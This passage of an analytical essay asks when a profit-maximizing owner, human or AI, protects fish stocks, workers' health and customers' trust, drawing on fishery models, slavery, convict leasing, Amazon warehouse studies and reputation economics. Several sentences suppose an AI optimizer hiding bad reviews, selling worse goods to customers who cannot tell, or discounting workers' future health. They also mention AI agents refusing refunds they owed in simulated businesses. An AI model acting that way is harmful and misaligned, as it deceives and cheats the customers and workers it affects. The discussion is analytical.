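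Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, still maintain that the fear of extinction under private ownership is "not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton reply in a comment that extinction "cannot be presumed", even when the species grows very slowly and the owner has a much higher discount rate.

Much of the disagreement depends on two exponents, α and β, in the formula for the catch, qEᵅxᵝ, where E is fishing effort, x is the stock and q is a constant. If an owner takes the same fraction of a shrinking stock every year, the cost per fish rises without limit only if α + β is greater than 1. In that case extinction never pays (leaving aside minimum viable stocks, discussed below). If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction the most profitable policy. For one of the four fisheries in the 2007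 paper, Grafton and colleagues' estimates add up to exactly 1. Whether extinction could ever pay there therefore depends on prices and costs as well as on patience, which makes the optimistic result for that fishery less secure than the headline suggests.

Some species also have a low β because of how they live. Sinn mentions the Peruvian anchovy, which gathers in such dense schools that a boat may fill its nets easily down to the last catch. Price can also undo the protection. In *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, buyers pay more for a species as it gets rarer, so the price can rise faster than the cost of finding the last animals. That model assumes unregulated hunting, but Clark's first condition concerns price and cost, so rarity value could satisfy it for an owner too.

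Technology matters for the same reason. If better fish-finding halved the cost of catching a tonne in the example, the break-even stock would fall from 20,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and the owner with a 10 percent discount rate would keep about 16,000 tonnes instead of 29,000. Foresight would help an AI system see that scarce fish are expensive to catch, but its skill at catching them would lower that expense and weaken its reason to conserve them.

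Many researchers doubt that harvesting alone often drives a species extinct. Fraser and colleagues report that the usual cause is heavy harvesting combined with something else, such as habitat loss. Rising harvest costs protect a forest species from hunters, but not from an owner who could earn more by clearing its forest to grow crops.

### Stocks that are already small

So far the owner's target has not depended on the stock's initial size, because the price stays the same however much the owner sells at once. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop that assumption and let the benefit from each extra fish fall as the year's catch rises. Extinction is still the best policy when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the stock starts small. An owner of a large stock would have to spread its sales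 over many years anyway, and may do better to keep fishing indefinitely.

Small stocks are even more vulnerable when there is a minimum viable stock, below which deaths outnumber births and the population dies out by itself. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proves that if an owner can still fish profitably below this minimum, extinction is the best policy whenever the stock starts close enough to the minimum. This holds at any positive discount rate, though at a lower rate the stock must start closer.

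The reason is that a population just above its minimum grows extremely slowly. Suppose the minimum is 10,000 tonnes, the stock is 10,100 tonnes, and fishing is free, as before. Only the 100 tonnes above the minimum produce any net growth. Even if this surplus grew by 5 percent every year, the whole stock would take about 109 years to reach 30,000 tonnes. If the fishery could then supply 1,250 tonnes a year forever, that supply would be worth 62,500 tonnes at the time, at a discount rate of 2 percent, but only about 7,200 tonnes today. The owner can sell 10,100 tonnes now, so it sells the whole stock, even though it conserved the 30,000-tonne stock in the earlier example at the same discount rate.

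Rising costs may not prevent extinction. In the example with a $2,000 fishing day, boats make money until the stock falls to 20,000 tonnes. If the species needed 25,000 tonnes to survive, boats could profitably fish it below that level, and the remaining fish would die out after the boats had stopped. Sinn had already written that accounting for this possibility was perhaps the more important step towards a realistic theory.

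An owner may exterminate a large stock but conserve a smaller one, as an example from Olson and Roy shows. Their species has an intrinsic growth rate of 10 percent, and it grows faster at first as its numbers rise. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the owner stops fishing when the stock is low, waits for it to recover and never causes extinction. At 45 percent, the owner exterminates small stocks and conserves large ones. At 47 percent, it exterminates both small and large stocks and conserves only those in between. With a large stock, an extra fish left in the sea adds less to later profit, so the owner would take so many that the remainder fell into the range where extinction pays. It therefore does better to take them all at once. Discount rates of 45 and 47 percent are far above what a normal company would use, so the example is less a forecast than a warning against assuming that larger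 stocks are always safer.

The result about minimum viable stocks matters more in practice. Cropper notes that unregulated fishing may be what brought a stock close to its minimum. That could be the worst time to hand the fishery to a patient, profit-maximizing manager, human or AI, and rely on its self-interest. A temporary fishing ban before the handover would let the stock recover, so that the same manager would profit more from conserving it. Maximizing profit can also endanger a species that is caught alongside a more valuable one. *Interspecific Resource Competition Effects on Fisheries Revenue* models sole and plaice caught together, and finds that maximizing total revenue can wipe out the plaice, because sole sells for almost ten times as much.

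### What happens when fishers get secure rights

Few real fisheries have a single owner. The nearest common arrangement is the catch share, which gives a fisher or a group a secure right to a fixed fraction of the total permitted catch. Ray Hilborn, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, told the University of Washington that maximizing profit would work only under such arrangements, because otherwise the fisher with the bigger boat takes the fish that others leave. On land, Fraser and colleagues cite the vicuña, a wild relative of the llama, as a case where a change in property rights reversed a decline. Hunters had almost wiped out the vicuña before local communities in the Andes gained the right to shear the animals and sell their valuable fibre.

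The best-known statistical test is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, which Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham published in Science in 2008. They compiled catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted catch shares by the end of that period. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10 percent of its recorded peak. Fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely as the rest to have collapsed by 2003. Because governments do not assign catch shares at random, they also compared similar fisheries with one another and looked at changes within the same fishery over time, and the advantage remained.

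Catches are an imperfect measure of fish stocks, however. A regulator who cuts the quota to let a stock recover also cuts the catch, and a fleet can keep its catch up for a while by working harder on a shrinking stock. Timothy Essington's 2010 study of 15 North American catch share programmes used more direct measures. On average, the programmes reduced the amount of fish that boats threw back, but they did not significantly change the typical level of the other indicators, including the state of the fish populations. They did make several indicators, such as the fraction of the stock caught, much steadier from year to year.

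Neither study shows what an owner would do without regulation. Under most catch share systems, a public authority sets the total catch and the fishers only divide it. Secure rights may make fishers more willing to accept a low total, as Grafton and colleagues hope, but some of the benefit may come from the enforced limit itself. Bromley (2009) similarly criticizes the wider enthusiasm for privatizing fisheries as an excuse for governments to stop managing them. The evidence supports giving an AI system in charge of a fishery a secure share under a catch limit much more than it supports removing the limit.

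### Whether people and learning systems find the sustainable catch

The theory also assumes that the owner knows how the stock grows, but people often don't. Struben describes experiments by Erling Moxnes in which participants managed a fishery or a reindeer pasture without any rivals and still overused it. They misjudged how long the stock would take to respond to their decisions. Competition cannot explain the overuse, and this misjudgment can explain it even if the participants were patient.

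Machine learning may do better here. In *Deep reinforcement learning for conservation decisions* (2022), Marcus Lapeyrolerie, Carl Boettiger and two colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system to set the yearly catch in a simulated fishery. The system learned by trial and error from a numerical reward that depended on the catch, without being given the equation for the growth of the fish stock. Mathematicians know that the best policy for a simple fishery like this is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the sea each year, catch whatever exceeds it, and stop fishing when the stock is below it. The system learned a policy very close to that.

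Boettiger and other colleagues followed this in 2023 with *Pretty Darn Good Control*, which uses a harder simulation of three interacting populations. The learned policy did better than the two standard rules in fishery management, which are to leave a fixed stock or catch a fixed fraction. It resembled the first rule, except that the amount it left depended on the populations of the other species.

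So a single learning agent can find a sustainable harvest without valuing fish, at least in simulation. But it learns over many simulated seasons and can wipe out the stock repeatedly in the process. The owner of a real fishery has only one stock and might have to rely on a simulator whose growth rates are wrong.

Better learning also doesn't change which policy is most profitable. Reinforcement learning usually uses a discount factor. With one decision a year, a factor of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1 percent, and the best policy in the fishery with ρ = 0.05, where fishing costs nothing, would keep a stock of about 40,000 tonnes. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to about 11 percent, and the best policy would be to catch everything.

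## Worker health: who gets the benefit of keeping people well

An employer that pays for medical care or accepts a slower pace this year may capture only part of the return, because workers can leave and a different employer then gets some of the extra output. Fish that a fishery's owner leaves in the sea, by contrast, still belong to the owner next year.

### Why turnover discourages spending on health

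*Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System* (Fang and Gavazza, 2011) analyses this problem for the United States, where most people of working age get health insurance through an employer. The model has two periods. In the first, an employer and a worker agree on a wage and an amount of medical care, which costs p per unit. The care improves the worker's health in the second period, h, and a worker with health h produces output f(h).

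With probability q, the worker leaves before the second period. She is just as productive in her next job, but she earns only v(h) there, which is less than f(h) because the labor market has frictions, such as the difficulty of finding a new job. The model also assumes that v rises more slowly with health than f does, so the next employer keeps part of the gain from any improvement. The employer and the worker together do best when

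[q × v′(h) + (1 − q) × f′(h)] × (health gained per unit of care) = p.

The best amount of care for society comes from replacing the whole bracket with f′(h), because better health raises output by f′(h) wherever she works. Since v′ is smaller than f′, the pair buys too little care, and the shortfall grows as q rises.

For example, $1 of care might raise a worker's output next year by $1.20 and her wage elsewhere by 60 cents. If she has a 10 percent chance of leaving, she and her employer can together expect $1.14 back, so they buy the care. At 50 percent they can expect only 90 cents, so they don't. They break even at a one in three chance. The model doesn't discount future returns, so even a perfectly patient worker and employer underinvest.

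If the employer and worker split the gain from staying together equally, the employer can expect only 27 cents of the $1.14. Employers in the model still buy the care because they compete for workers, who accept a lower wage now in exchange for better health and higher pay later. An AI system that maximized only the employer's profit would therefore have less reason to protect workers' health if they couldn't tell what it was doing for them. Workers can compare insurance plans fairly easily, but few can judge what ten years of lifting will do to their spine.

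### Medical spending before and after retirement

Fang and Gavazza tested their predictions on two American surveys. For people still working, they used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which records household health care spending. For people over 66, they used the Health and Retirement Study, which records the longest job each person held. Simply comparing people who had long and short jobs could mislead, because cautious people may both keep their jobs longer and see doctors more often, and because illness can end a job. So they relied on plant closures, which cut jobs short for reasons unrelated to any one worker's health.

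They estimated that 10 percent more time in a job raises a worker's yearly medical spending by 5 to 8 percent. Workers with longer tenure were also more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year and to have an employer that offered a health plan. By contrast, retirees whose main job had lasted 10 percent longer spent about 6.5 percent less on medical care, and fewer of them reported poor health.

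The size of the effect for workers depends heavily on the method. When the estimate doesn't use plant closures, 10 percent more tenure is associated with only about 0.3 percent more spending, so the larger figures depend on the assumption that closures affect medical spending only through tenure. A comparison with Britain gives the explanation some support. Because Britain has a national health service, employers there don't normally pay for their workers' care, and workers with longer tenure were no more likely to see a doctor. Fang and Gavazza (2007), in *Dynamic Inefficiencies in Employment-Based Health Insurance System Theory and Evidence*, had also found that American employers in high-turnover industries were much less likely to offer insurance, and that the plans they did offer had higher deductibles.

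Fang and Gavazza estimate the lifetime effect by comparing two people who work for 45 years and are retired for 15, one of whom typically stayed in each job one standard deviation longer than the other. The person with longer job tenure spends about $500 more a year on health care while working, or $22,500 in total, and about $4,160 less a year in retirement, or roughly $62,500 in total. Each extra dollar spent early saves about $2.80 later. They call the calculation very rough, and a different measure of the spread in tenure lowers the saving to $1.70.

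The calculation also leaves out discounting. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra spending is worth about $8,900 at the start of the career and the later saving about $4,800. Fang and Gavazza note that medical prices had been rising faster than the interest rate, which would offset the effect of discounting. Patience makes little difference to the employer anyway, because most of the saving goes to Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

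### Slavery after the slave trade closed

The history of forced labor is a grim test of the same reasoning, because the law gave some employers much stronger claims than others on a person's future work. Slave owners had the strongest claim, since they took all of a person's future labor by force and could sell that person at any time. But an owner who cared only about profit would spend no more on keeping someone alive than a replacement would cost.

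While ships kept bringing captives from Africa, Caribbean planters could often replace enslaved workers cheaply. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain turned abolitionist, wrote in 1788 about a conversation he had in Antigua in 1751. A man there told him that planters had calculated it was cheaper to work people to exhaustion and buy others than to treat them moderately into old age. Newton was writing for a campaign and relied on one man's account from decades earlier, but historians have found that deaths exceeded births in most of the sugar colonies.

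The price of enslaved people rose in the late eighteenth century, and planters began to take more interest in their survival and in births. Jamaica's slave law of 1792 exempted mothers of six living children from hard labor. J. R. Ward's *British West Indian Slavery, 1750–1834* traces improvements in food and medical care over these decades. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, cutting off the supply from Africa. Yet Barry Higman's work on the colonies' population records shows that the number of enslaved people in the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 665,000 in 1834. The number grew in Barbados, but deaths continued to exceed births in Jamaica and most other sugar colonies.

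So the higher price of replacing enslaved workers seems to have changed planters' policies, but not enough to keep the population from shrinking. Both results have other possible causes. Planters were also under political pressure, and colonial assemblies passed milder laws partly to keep Parliament from intervening. After 1807, the people who had come from Africa as young adults were growing older, which would have raised the death rate even if treatment had improved. In the United States, which banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, the enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, but births there had already exceeded deaths for decades before the ban.

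An owner's interest in future labor did not protect enslaved people equally at all ages. The economic historian Richard Steckel studied the heights of enslaved Americans and found that young children were extremely short, a sign of severe malnutrition, and that nearly half of all children died before the age of five. Those who survived grew quickly in their teens, once they were working in the fields and getting more food. In *Optimal Food Allocation in a Slave Economy* (2003), Ray Rees, John Komlos and two colleagues argued that underfeeding children in this way could have maximized an owner's profit. If they are right, even an owner who stood to profit from a person's whole working life could have had a financial reason to starve that person as a child.

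Comparisons within one place avoid some of these problems. American owners often hired out enslaved people by the year, and the hirer had no stake in their health once the year ended. Jonathan Martin's *Divided Mastery* describes owners who wrote limits on dangerous work into the contracts and sued over injuries. The journalist Frederick Law Olmsted, traveling in Alabama in the 1850s, watched a crew slide cotton bales down a steep bank to a steamboat. Enslaved men worked at the top, and Irish laborers caught the bales at the bottom. The mate said the enslaved men were worth too much to risk, whereas nobody would lose anything if an Irishman broke his back. This is only one anecdote, but it compares men doing the same job on the same day.

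### Convict leasing

After the Civil War, southern states leased prisoners to mines, railroads and plantations. Most were Black men, many convicted of petty offences. A lessee could use a prisoner's labor only until the sentence ended, and if the prisoner died, the courts would supply another. The title of historian Matthew Mancini's book on the system, *One Dies, Get Another*, comes from a remark of the time that contrasted leased convicts with the enslaved people employers had once owned.

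David Oshinsky, in *Worse Than Slavery*, puts the yearly death rate among Mississippi's convicts in the 1880s at 9 to 16 percent. In several northern prisons it was around 1 percent. Short horizons do not fully explain this difference. Georgia signed twenty-year leases in 1876, so its lessees could plan far ahead, but the leases gave them a continuing supply of prisoners, and they gained nothing from keeping any one man healthy beyond his release.

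Other causes also raised death rates. Mines and railroad camps killed free workers too, though free workers could quit. Some prisoners were already ill when they arrived from county jails. State inspection was weak, and many white officials and voters cared little whether Black prisoners lived. The high death rates fit what one would expect if employers neglect workers' health when they don't benefit from protecting it, but it isn't possible to tell from the rates how much of the neglect came from the lease itself.

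### Marx's answer to the farsighted employer

In chapter 10 of *Capital* (1867), on the working day, Karl Marx granted that overwork shortens workers' lives and raises the cost of replacing them, so employers' own interest would seem to favor a normal working day. But he argued that employers see a constant surplus of people. Factories wore out one generation of workers and took on new ones from the countryside, just as planters had relied on the slave trade. He concluded that capital is "reckless of the health or length of life of the labourer" unless society compels it to be otherwise.

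Marx thought individual employers did this because competition forced them to, not out of ill will. He pointed to 26 Staffordshire pottery firms that petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit children's hours because none of them could afford to do so alone.

Marx's claim goes too far as a universal one. Many American employers pay for health insurance that no law requires, and Fang and Gavazza find that this is more common where workers stay longer. Marx's reasoning is strongest where replacements are plentiful and cheap. It also implies that employers would take more care of workers when replacements are scarce.

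### Amazon's labor supply

Amazon came close to testing that implication. *Leaked Amazon memo warns the company is running out of people* (Del Rey, June 2022) describes internal research from mid-2021, in which Amazon's researchers forecast that, if the company carried on as usual, it would exhaust the available labor supply for its US warehouses by 2024. They expected this to happen around Phoenix by the end of 2021 and in California's Inland Empire, east of Los Angeles, a year later. For every 100 jobs at Amazon, 123 people left in 2019 and 159 in 2020, compared with 46 and 59 in American transportation and warehousing as a whole.

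Turnover this high removes most of an employer's reason to prevent slow injuries. Imagine a strain that costs nothing now but will reduce a worker's output by $3,000 in three years' time. If everyone is equally likely to leave at any moment, the expected loss to the present employer, before any discounting, is as follows:

| Departures per 100 jobs each year | Chance the worker is still there after three years | Expected loss to the employer |
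|---|---|---|
| 159 (Amazon in 2020) | 0.8% | $25 |
| 59 (the sector in 2020) | 17% | $510 |
| 10 | 74% | $2,220 |

Real warehouses have a core of long-serving staff, so the first figure is too low for these workers and probably too high for a new recruit. Turnover is also partly the employer's choice. According to Del Rey, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos had feared that people who stayed too long would become complacent or disgruntled. A company that wants workers to leave soon has little reason to protect their future health, and injuries will make more of them leave.

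The forecast concerned a different stock, the number of people living nearby who would still take a job at Amazon. A small company could wear out its workers without noticeably shrinking that pool. Amazon hired so many people that when it wore out its workers, much of the resulting shortage fell on Amazon itself, so it had an interest in conserving the pool, somewhat as a fishery owner has an interest in conserving fish.

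The researchers considered six ways to delay the shortage. Returning turnover to its 2019 level or raising the minimum wage by $1.50 an hour would each delay it by three years. Meeting Amazon's existing goal of raising productivity by 25 percent through automation would help only slightly. The other three options were hiring more efficiently, getting more hours out of existing staff, and building new warehouses where more people were available, all of which would stretch the labor supply without making workers healthier.

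In Phoenix, where turnover reached 205 percent in 2020, a former manager told Del Rey that the company was so worried about losing people that it was almost impossible to get fired. If that is accurate, the shortage of workers did lead the company to treat them less harshly there, at least for a time.

Amazon disputes the memo's importance. A spokesperson told Mellor (2022), in *Amazon's warehouse problems?*, that it was one of many drafts that test assumptions, that nobody had used it to make decisions, and that hiring was going well in Phoenix, the Inland Empire and elsewhere. The predicted labor shortage does not seem to have happened. *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, October 2026) reported record seasonal hiring plans. The forecast may have been wrong, or Amazon may have avoided the shortage by changing its practices. The forecast assumed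 business as usual, and Amazon had raised its average starting wage to more than $18 an hour by late 2021.

### Speed and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

According to Senate HELP Committee staff, Project Soteria, Amazon's internal study of the two pandemic policies, used data on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. In the study, a worker's risk of injury in some warehouses doubled after a first write-up for working too slowly. Every 15 extra hours of flexible time off lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent.

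After Amazon's leaders rejected the team's first proposals, the team looked for the fastest pace that would keep injuries below a set threshold. For one job, it calculated that workers could pick 341 items an hour instead of 282 without more injuries if Amazon also made other large changes, including much more unpaid time off. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, this approach does little for workers if the injury rate is already high.

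A second study, Project Elderwand, concluded that workers in this job should pick no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their lower backs. They picked 2,398 on average. The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19 percent, and suggested that software could enforce it by requiring breaks. They proposed a first trial that would be judged by its effect on operations and customers, and its sample would be too small to measure any effect on injuries. Amazon did not adopt the limit.

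In its reply, Amazon calls Soteria analytically unsound and says the Elderwand pilot showed that the breaks were ineffective. It reports that between 2019 and 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28 percent and its rate of injuries that cause missed work fell by 75 percent, while deliveries got faster. It attributes the extra speed to keeping products closer to customers. After six weeks of testimony, a judge in Washington state ruled that regulators had not established that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. The company told GeekWire that the report came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the committee, and not from the committee itself.

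The falling injury rates do not refute the internal studies, because better equipment and shorter routes can make a warehouse safer over the years even if working faster on a given day still raises the risk. The judge's ruling is stronger evidence for Amazon, because the court heard criticism of Soteria's methods as well as its results. Even if Soteria was right about speed, outsiders don't know how much output the company later loses when a worker is injured, so they can't tell whether fewer injuries would have made up for a slower pace.

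Amazon is automating more of its work, which may weaken its interest in workers' health by making it less dependent on them. Fortune (2025), drawing on documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the company aimed to automate 75 percent of operations. Amazon expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and to save about 30 cents on each item. According to Times reporting reprinted in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, executives hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, avoiding the need to hire more than 600,000 people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Explores Robotics Path That May Sideline 600,000 Jobs* describes the figures as one team's roadmap, not a company-wide directive.

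In August 2026, *Amazon eyes 'fully automated' delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) reported on Project Tetromino, an internal effort to fully automate delivery stations, the last stop before a parcel reaches the customer. By October, Amazon had more than a million robots and planned to more than double its number of robotic arms within the year, according to BBC reporting relayed by InternetUA in *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). It still employed over 1.5 million people.

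Robots can also affect the health of the workers who remain. Amazon says its robots take over the heaviest and riskiest tasks. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses between 2017 and 2020. Amazon calls such findings flawed and out of date.

### Diseases that take thirty years

A strained back can reduce output within weeks, but some occupational diseases take decades to appear. Breathing in asbestos, a mineral that builders and shipyards once used widely for insulation, can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. An optimizer that discounts future costs at 7 percent a year would count a cost 30 years away at 1/1.07³⁰, or about 13 percent, of its full size.

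| Years until the cost | Counts for, at 2% | At 7% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| 10 | 82% | 51% | 25% |
| 20 | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 30 | 55% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 45% | 7% | 0.4% |

Suppose that ventilation costing $20,000 per worker would prevent a disease that is certain to cost $100,000 in 30 years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the future cost is worth about $13,000 today, so even an employer that expects to pay all of it won't install the ventilation. At 2 percent, the cost is worth about $55,000 today, so a more patient employer will install it. But if that patient employer expects to pay only a third of the cost, its share is worth about $18,000 today, and it won't install the ventilation either.

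An employer's share may well be that small. After 30 years most of the workers have moved to other jobs or retired, so their illness no longer reduces the output of the company that exposed them. The company's remaining stake in their health is mostly the chance that a court or a compensation law will make it pay.

Ignorance explains only some of the harm to workers. In 1930 the British factory inspectors Merewether and Price reported that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs, including about four in five of those with at least 20 years in the industry. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a doctor for the American manufacturer Johns-Manville, advised against telling men about their asbestosis while they could still work. He could foresee the harm, but one of his reasons was that the company could go on benefiting from the men's experience.

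The costs did eventually reach Johns-Manville, which filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 asbestos lawsuits pending and many more on the way. Bankruptcy also limits how much such costs can influence earlier decisions, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 billion causes $5 billion of disease, an optimizer that maximizes shareholder value has no reason to count the other $4 billion, even if it weighs future losses as heavily as present ones.

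## Customer trust: when honesty pays and when only its appearance does

Customers can punish a company much sooner than workers with asbestos disease could, because they can stop buying from it. A seller that cheats them therefore risks losing future sales. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when this risk is large enough to keep a seller honest. In their model, no court enforces the seller's promises, and the seller's managers maximize wealth and "place no value on honesty per se", so any honesty comes from self-interest.

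### What a cheating seller would lose

Suppose a shop promises high quality, which buyers can check only after they have paid. It can gain $100,000 once by delivering the cheapest version instead. Every buyer then hears about it and leaves, and the shop loses its *premium*, the amount by which its income exceeds the cost of supplying high quality. A premium of $10,000 a year is worth $200,000 at a discount rate of 5 percent, twice the gain from cheating, so the shop stays honest. At any rate above 10 percent, the premium would be worth less than $100,000 and the shop would cheat.

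A shop that earns no premium has nothing to lose, so it cheats however patient it is. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers know this, so they disbelieve a promise of high quality if the price is too low to make honesty worthwhile. They willingly pay more as a kind of "protection money". The extra profit attracts new sellers, who can't undercut the price without losing buyers' confidence. They compete instead by spending on things that would become worthless if they cheated, such as a famous logo or an ornate shopfront. This spending works as collateral, so advertising can reassure customers even if it tells them nothing about the product.

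The premium can't keep the shop honest if buyers know when it will close. The shop would cheat in its last year, so buyers wouldn't pay a premium that year. It would then have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If buyers know only that the shop will close someday, the premium can still keep it honest.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Now suppose that buyers trace only 40 percent of cheating to the shop, because it can often blame a supplier or a courier. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $80,000, and cheating pays. Keeping the gain from cheating at $100,000, the conditions for honesty change as follows:

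| Chance that buyers trace the cheating | Expected loss at 5% | Honesty pays below a discount rate of | Yearly premium needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | 10% | $5,000 |
| 40% | $80,000 | 4% | $12,500 |
| 10% | $20,000 | 1% | $50,000 |
| 1% | $2,000 | 0.1% | $500,000 |

If buyers notice the poor quality but can't tell which company supplied it, they may avoid the whole industry. The cheating company then bears only a small part of the loss, which is a failure of capture.

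*Trust* is what customers believe about a seller, and *trustworthiness* is what they get from it. The premium depends on trust, so trustworthiness earns a return only to the extent that customers can find out about it. A seller can therefore also protect its premium by making its failures harder to trace. If the shop could reduce the chance of discovery from 100 to 40 percent for less than $20,000, it would pay to do so and then cheat.

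A more patient shop is less willing to cheat, but once it has cheated or made an honest mistake, it has a stronger reason to hide it. Eliminating a 40 percent chance of discovery is worth $80,000 at a discount rate of 5 percent and $200,000 at 2 percent. Customers would quickly notice if an AI system refused refunds it owed, as some AI agents have done in simulated businesses, but they might never notice if it hid bad reviews.

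### When buyers cannot judge quality even after use

Economists call a product a *credence good* if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. A car may run well after a repair whether or not it needed the new part, and someone who takes a vitamin pill can't tell whether it did anything. Such products belong near the bottom of the table, where honesty would pay only if the seller were extremely patient or the premium enormous. Rogerson (1981) analysed the less extreme case, in which buyers learn something from using a product but sometimes misjudge it.

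Knowledgeable buyers can protect the others if there are enough of them. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a reply to Klein and Leffler, points out that a seller may keep quality high to retain the customers who can recognize it, even if the seller doesn't care about future sales. Suppose a shop has 100 customers and charges each $10 for a product that costs $6 to make well and $3 to make badly. Honest sales earn $400. If half the customers would recognize a bad product and walk away, cheating earns $350, so the shop stays honest. If only 30 would recognize it, cheating earns $490 and becomes more profitable than honesty.

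This protection depends on the shop not knowing who the knowledgeable customers are. If it knew, it could sell the good version to the 50 who can recognize it and the bad version to the rest, and earn $550. An AI system with a detailed record of each customer might be able to do that.

### Why reputations fade

Even when customers learn something from each sale, a good reputation may not last. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) study a long-lived seller whose customers each buy once and see only noisy evidence, such as reviews, of how it treated earlier customers. The customers think the seller might always deliver high quality, whatever its incentives, but it actually maximizes profit and would gain from cheating in any single sale. The paper proves that customers almost surely learn this eventually, so the seller can't keep its reputation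 for honesty forever.

Suppose honest service gets a bad review 10 percent of the time and cheating gets one 30 percent of the time. Customers who give a new seller a 50 percent chance of being the honest type, and expect the other type to cheat, lower that figure to 25 percent after one bad review. If they were already 99 percent sure the seller was honest, a bad review lowers it only to 97 percent. An established seller therefore loses very little by cheating once. But if it cheats on every sale, bad reviews build up, and customers' confidence falls to about 50 percent after roughly 30 sales.

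The seller can't escape this by having customers expect perfect honesty from both types. They would then put every bad review down to bad luck, and the seller would have no reason to be honest. (Cripps and colleagues use this argument for a simple kind of equilibrium and prove the result more generally.)

A more patient seller keeps its reputation for honesty longer, but still loses it eventually at any discount factor below 1. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in earlier work that a sufficiently patient seller can expect, at the start, to earn almost as much as if it could bind itself to be honest. If customers could observe its conduct perfectly, the seller could keep its reputation permanently, because a single lapse would expose it.

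A patient seller may therefore want customers to see more. In the paper's example, honest sales to trusting customers earn the seller 2 per period. With the review rates above, a patient seller whose type customers already know can average at most 1.5 in equilibrium, and this maximum approaches 2 as honest service gets fewer bad reviews. Such a seller might gain by inviting independent inspections. The same optimizer could have reasons to disclose or to conceal, depending on whether it has already done something customers would punish.

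Cripps and colleagues suggest that a seller's reputation can last only if something keeps making customers unsure again about what kind of seller they are facing. Changes of management might do this, because each new management would have to prove itself.

### How Google measured what poor ads cost it

These models assume that the seller knows how customers will respond, but Google had to find out by experiment. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines how Google search users learn to ignore the search engine's ads ("ads blindness") or to pay more attention to them ("ads sightedness").

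Internet companies usually test a change with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users see the new version while others keep seeing the old one. If the new version shows more ads, revenue may rise during a test lasting a week or two, because people need longer to learn that the ads aren't worth clicking. For example, 50 percent more ads might raise revenue by 20 percent at first. If users later became 25 percent less likely to click on each ad, revenue would end up 10 percent lower than before the change.

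Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The direct effect of B varies with the season and with other system updates, and these variations can be larger than the change in users' habits that the researchers want to measure. The team found it basically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

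Their first solution was a *post-period*. After several months of A and B, they showed both groups the same ads. Since users had been assigned to the groups at random, any remaining difference in clicking came from what the groups had learned. But this method gave no results until the treatment had ended.

The second solution, the *cookie-day* experiment, gave results while it was still running. A cookie is a small file that identifies a browser. The researchers showed B to one set of cookies throughout. Each day they also drew a new set from a large pool that normally saw A, and showed it B for that day only. Both sets saw B on the same day, but only the first had weeks or months of experience with it, so a difference in how often users in the two sets clicked measured learning.

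Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually moved towards a new level. It rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, including how relevant the ads were and how good the linked pages were. Poor ads made people less inclined to click on ads in general, leaving less attention for later ads.

Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing the auction that selects and orders its search ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

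This is a clear case of internalizing, since Google had a financial reason to show fewer and better ads whether or not it cared about its users. Better information led Google to act on that reason. But such information was hard to get even for Google, because each long-term study usually took about three months and the team had only a few to learn from. The researchers worked on search ads at Google, and their account includes no revenue figures. Users can also judge an ad soon after clicking on it, so the result is little evidence about qualities they can't observe, such as what a website does with their data.

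### More ads at Pandora, LinkedIn and an app store

Pandora, an American music streaming service, ran a much longer experiment with ads. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. It covered almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Each of nine groups, with about 1.8 million people apiece, got a different combination of the number and length of ad breaks, and a larger control group kept the usual schedule. The groups' averages ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour.

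Each extra ad per hour on Pandora reduced listening time in the experiment's final month by about 2.1 percent. Most of the drop came from people listening on fewer days or leaving altogether, and about 18 percent came from shorter listening on the days they used the service. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so an experiment lasting a month or two would have found only about a third of it.

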